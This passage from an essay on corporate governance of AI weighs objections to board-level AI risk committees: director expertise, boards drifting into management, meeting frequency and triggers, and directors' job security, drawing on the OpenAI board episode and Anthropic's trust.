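One objection is that directors don't know enough about AI, as APRA found at many companies. Companies could appoint experts or set up a technology committee, but good evidence that either improves results is hard to find. The laboratories have chosen people with different backgrounds. Christiano helped develop one of the main methods for training language models, while the two members of Anthropic's committee made their careers outside AI research. A few months of experience at two companies is too little to show which approach works better.

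Comparing a larger number of companies could mislead too. The Accord's signatories promised board committees after a summer of AI incidents. If they have more incidents next year than companies without such committees, that won't mean the committees caused the incidents. The signatories may have had riskier systems to begin with, or their committees may have found incidents that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

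Expertise also has to reach the people who decide. The Mid Staffordshire trust had staff with specialised technical knowledge but gave them little part in its decisions. The insurer's directors could deal with the reviewer breach without knowing how the model works, because what they needed was to understand a sample and ask why four places were empty. They would need more help to judge whether a retrained model is ready for launch, and an outside evaluator can provide it. If one director is an expert, the others still have to form their own view, as the *Healey* judgment required of directors approving accounts. Otherwise the board has in effect delegated the decision to one person.

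A second worry is that directors will begin to manage the company. If they choose which handlers to borrow or rewrite the reviewers' checklist, they can't judge the result independently, because they will be assessing their own decisions. In the example, the committee set the limit, chose among three remedies and checked the outcome, and it left the rest to the head of claims. Directors can also issue too many orders. Dixon-Woods and colleagues found that hospitals faced so many overlapping demands from outside bodies that some produced forms and procedures mainly to display compliance. A board that issues 40 orders a quarter could get the same result, and it would probably do more good by issuing six and following them up.

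Boards meet too rarely if every decision has to wait for a meeting. If the burst-pipe fault, which caused 17 extra wrong refusals a day, had begun the day after a quarterly meeting and nobody could act until the next one, it would have harmed about 1,500 people. Triggers solve most of this problem because managers can act the same day, following steps the directors agreed in advance. The committee then only needs to be able to meet within a week, by video if necessary. If fewer than half of its members can do that, the board has chosen the wrong members.

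The hardest problem is that directors may lose their seats if they use these powers. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board. The board had the formal power to dismiss him, but most of the staff threatened to leave, and the company could hardly have carried on without them.

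Anthropic's trust gives directors some protection, since neither the chief executive nor ordinary investors can simply vote out those it elects. But because the trust controls the board, stock exchange rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee, and the company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. A senior manager therefore helps propose some of the people who will oversee her, although this should matter less for the seats the trust fills.

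Most companies have no such trust. The insurer could at least require the full board to approve the removal of anyone from the risk committee, and to publish the reason. It could also give a departing member the right to send a written statement to shareholders and the regulator. A chief executive with the shareholders' support could still replace the whole committee. But the head of claims would still have to stop sending refusals when the handlers found the 31st wrong one, unless the new directors had formally changed that rule. If they had, the minutes would show who changed it.
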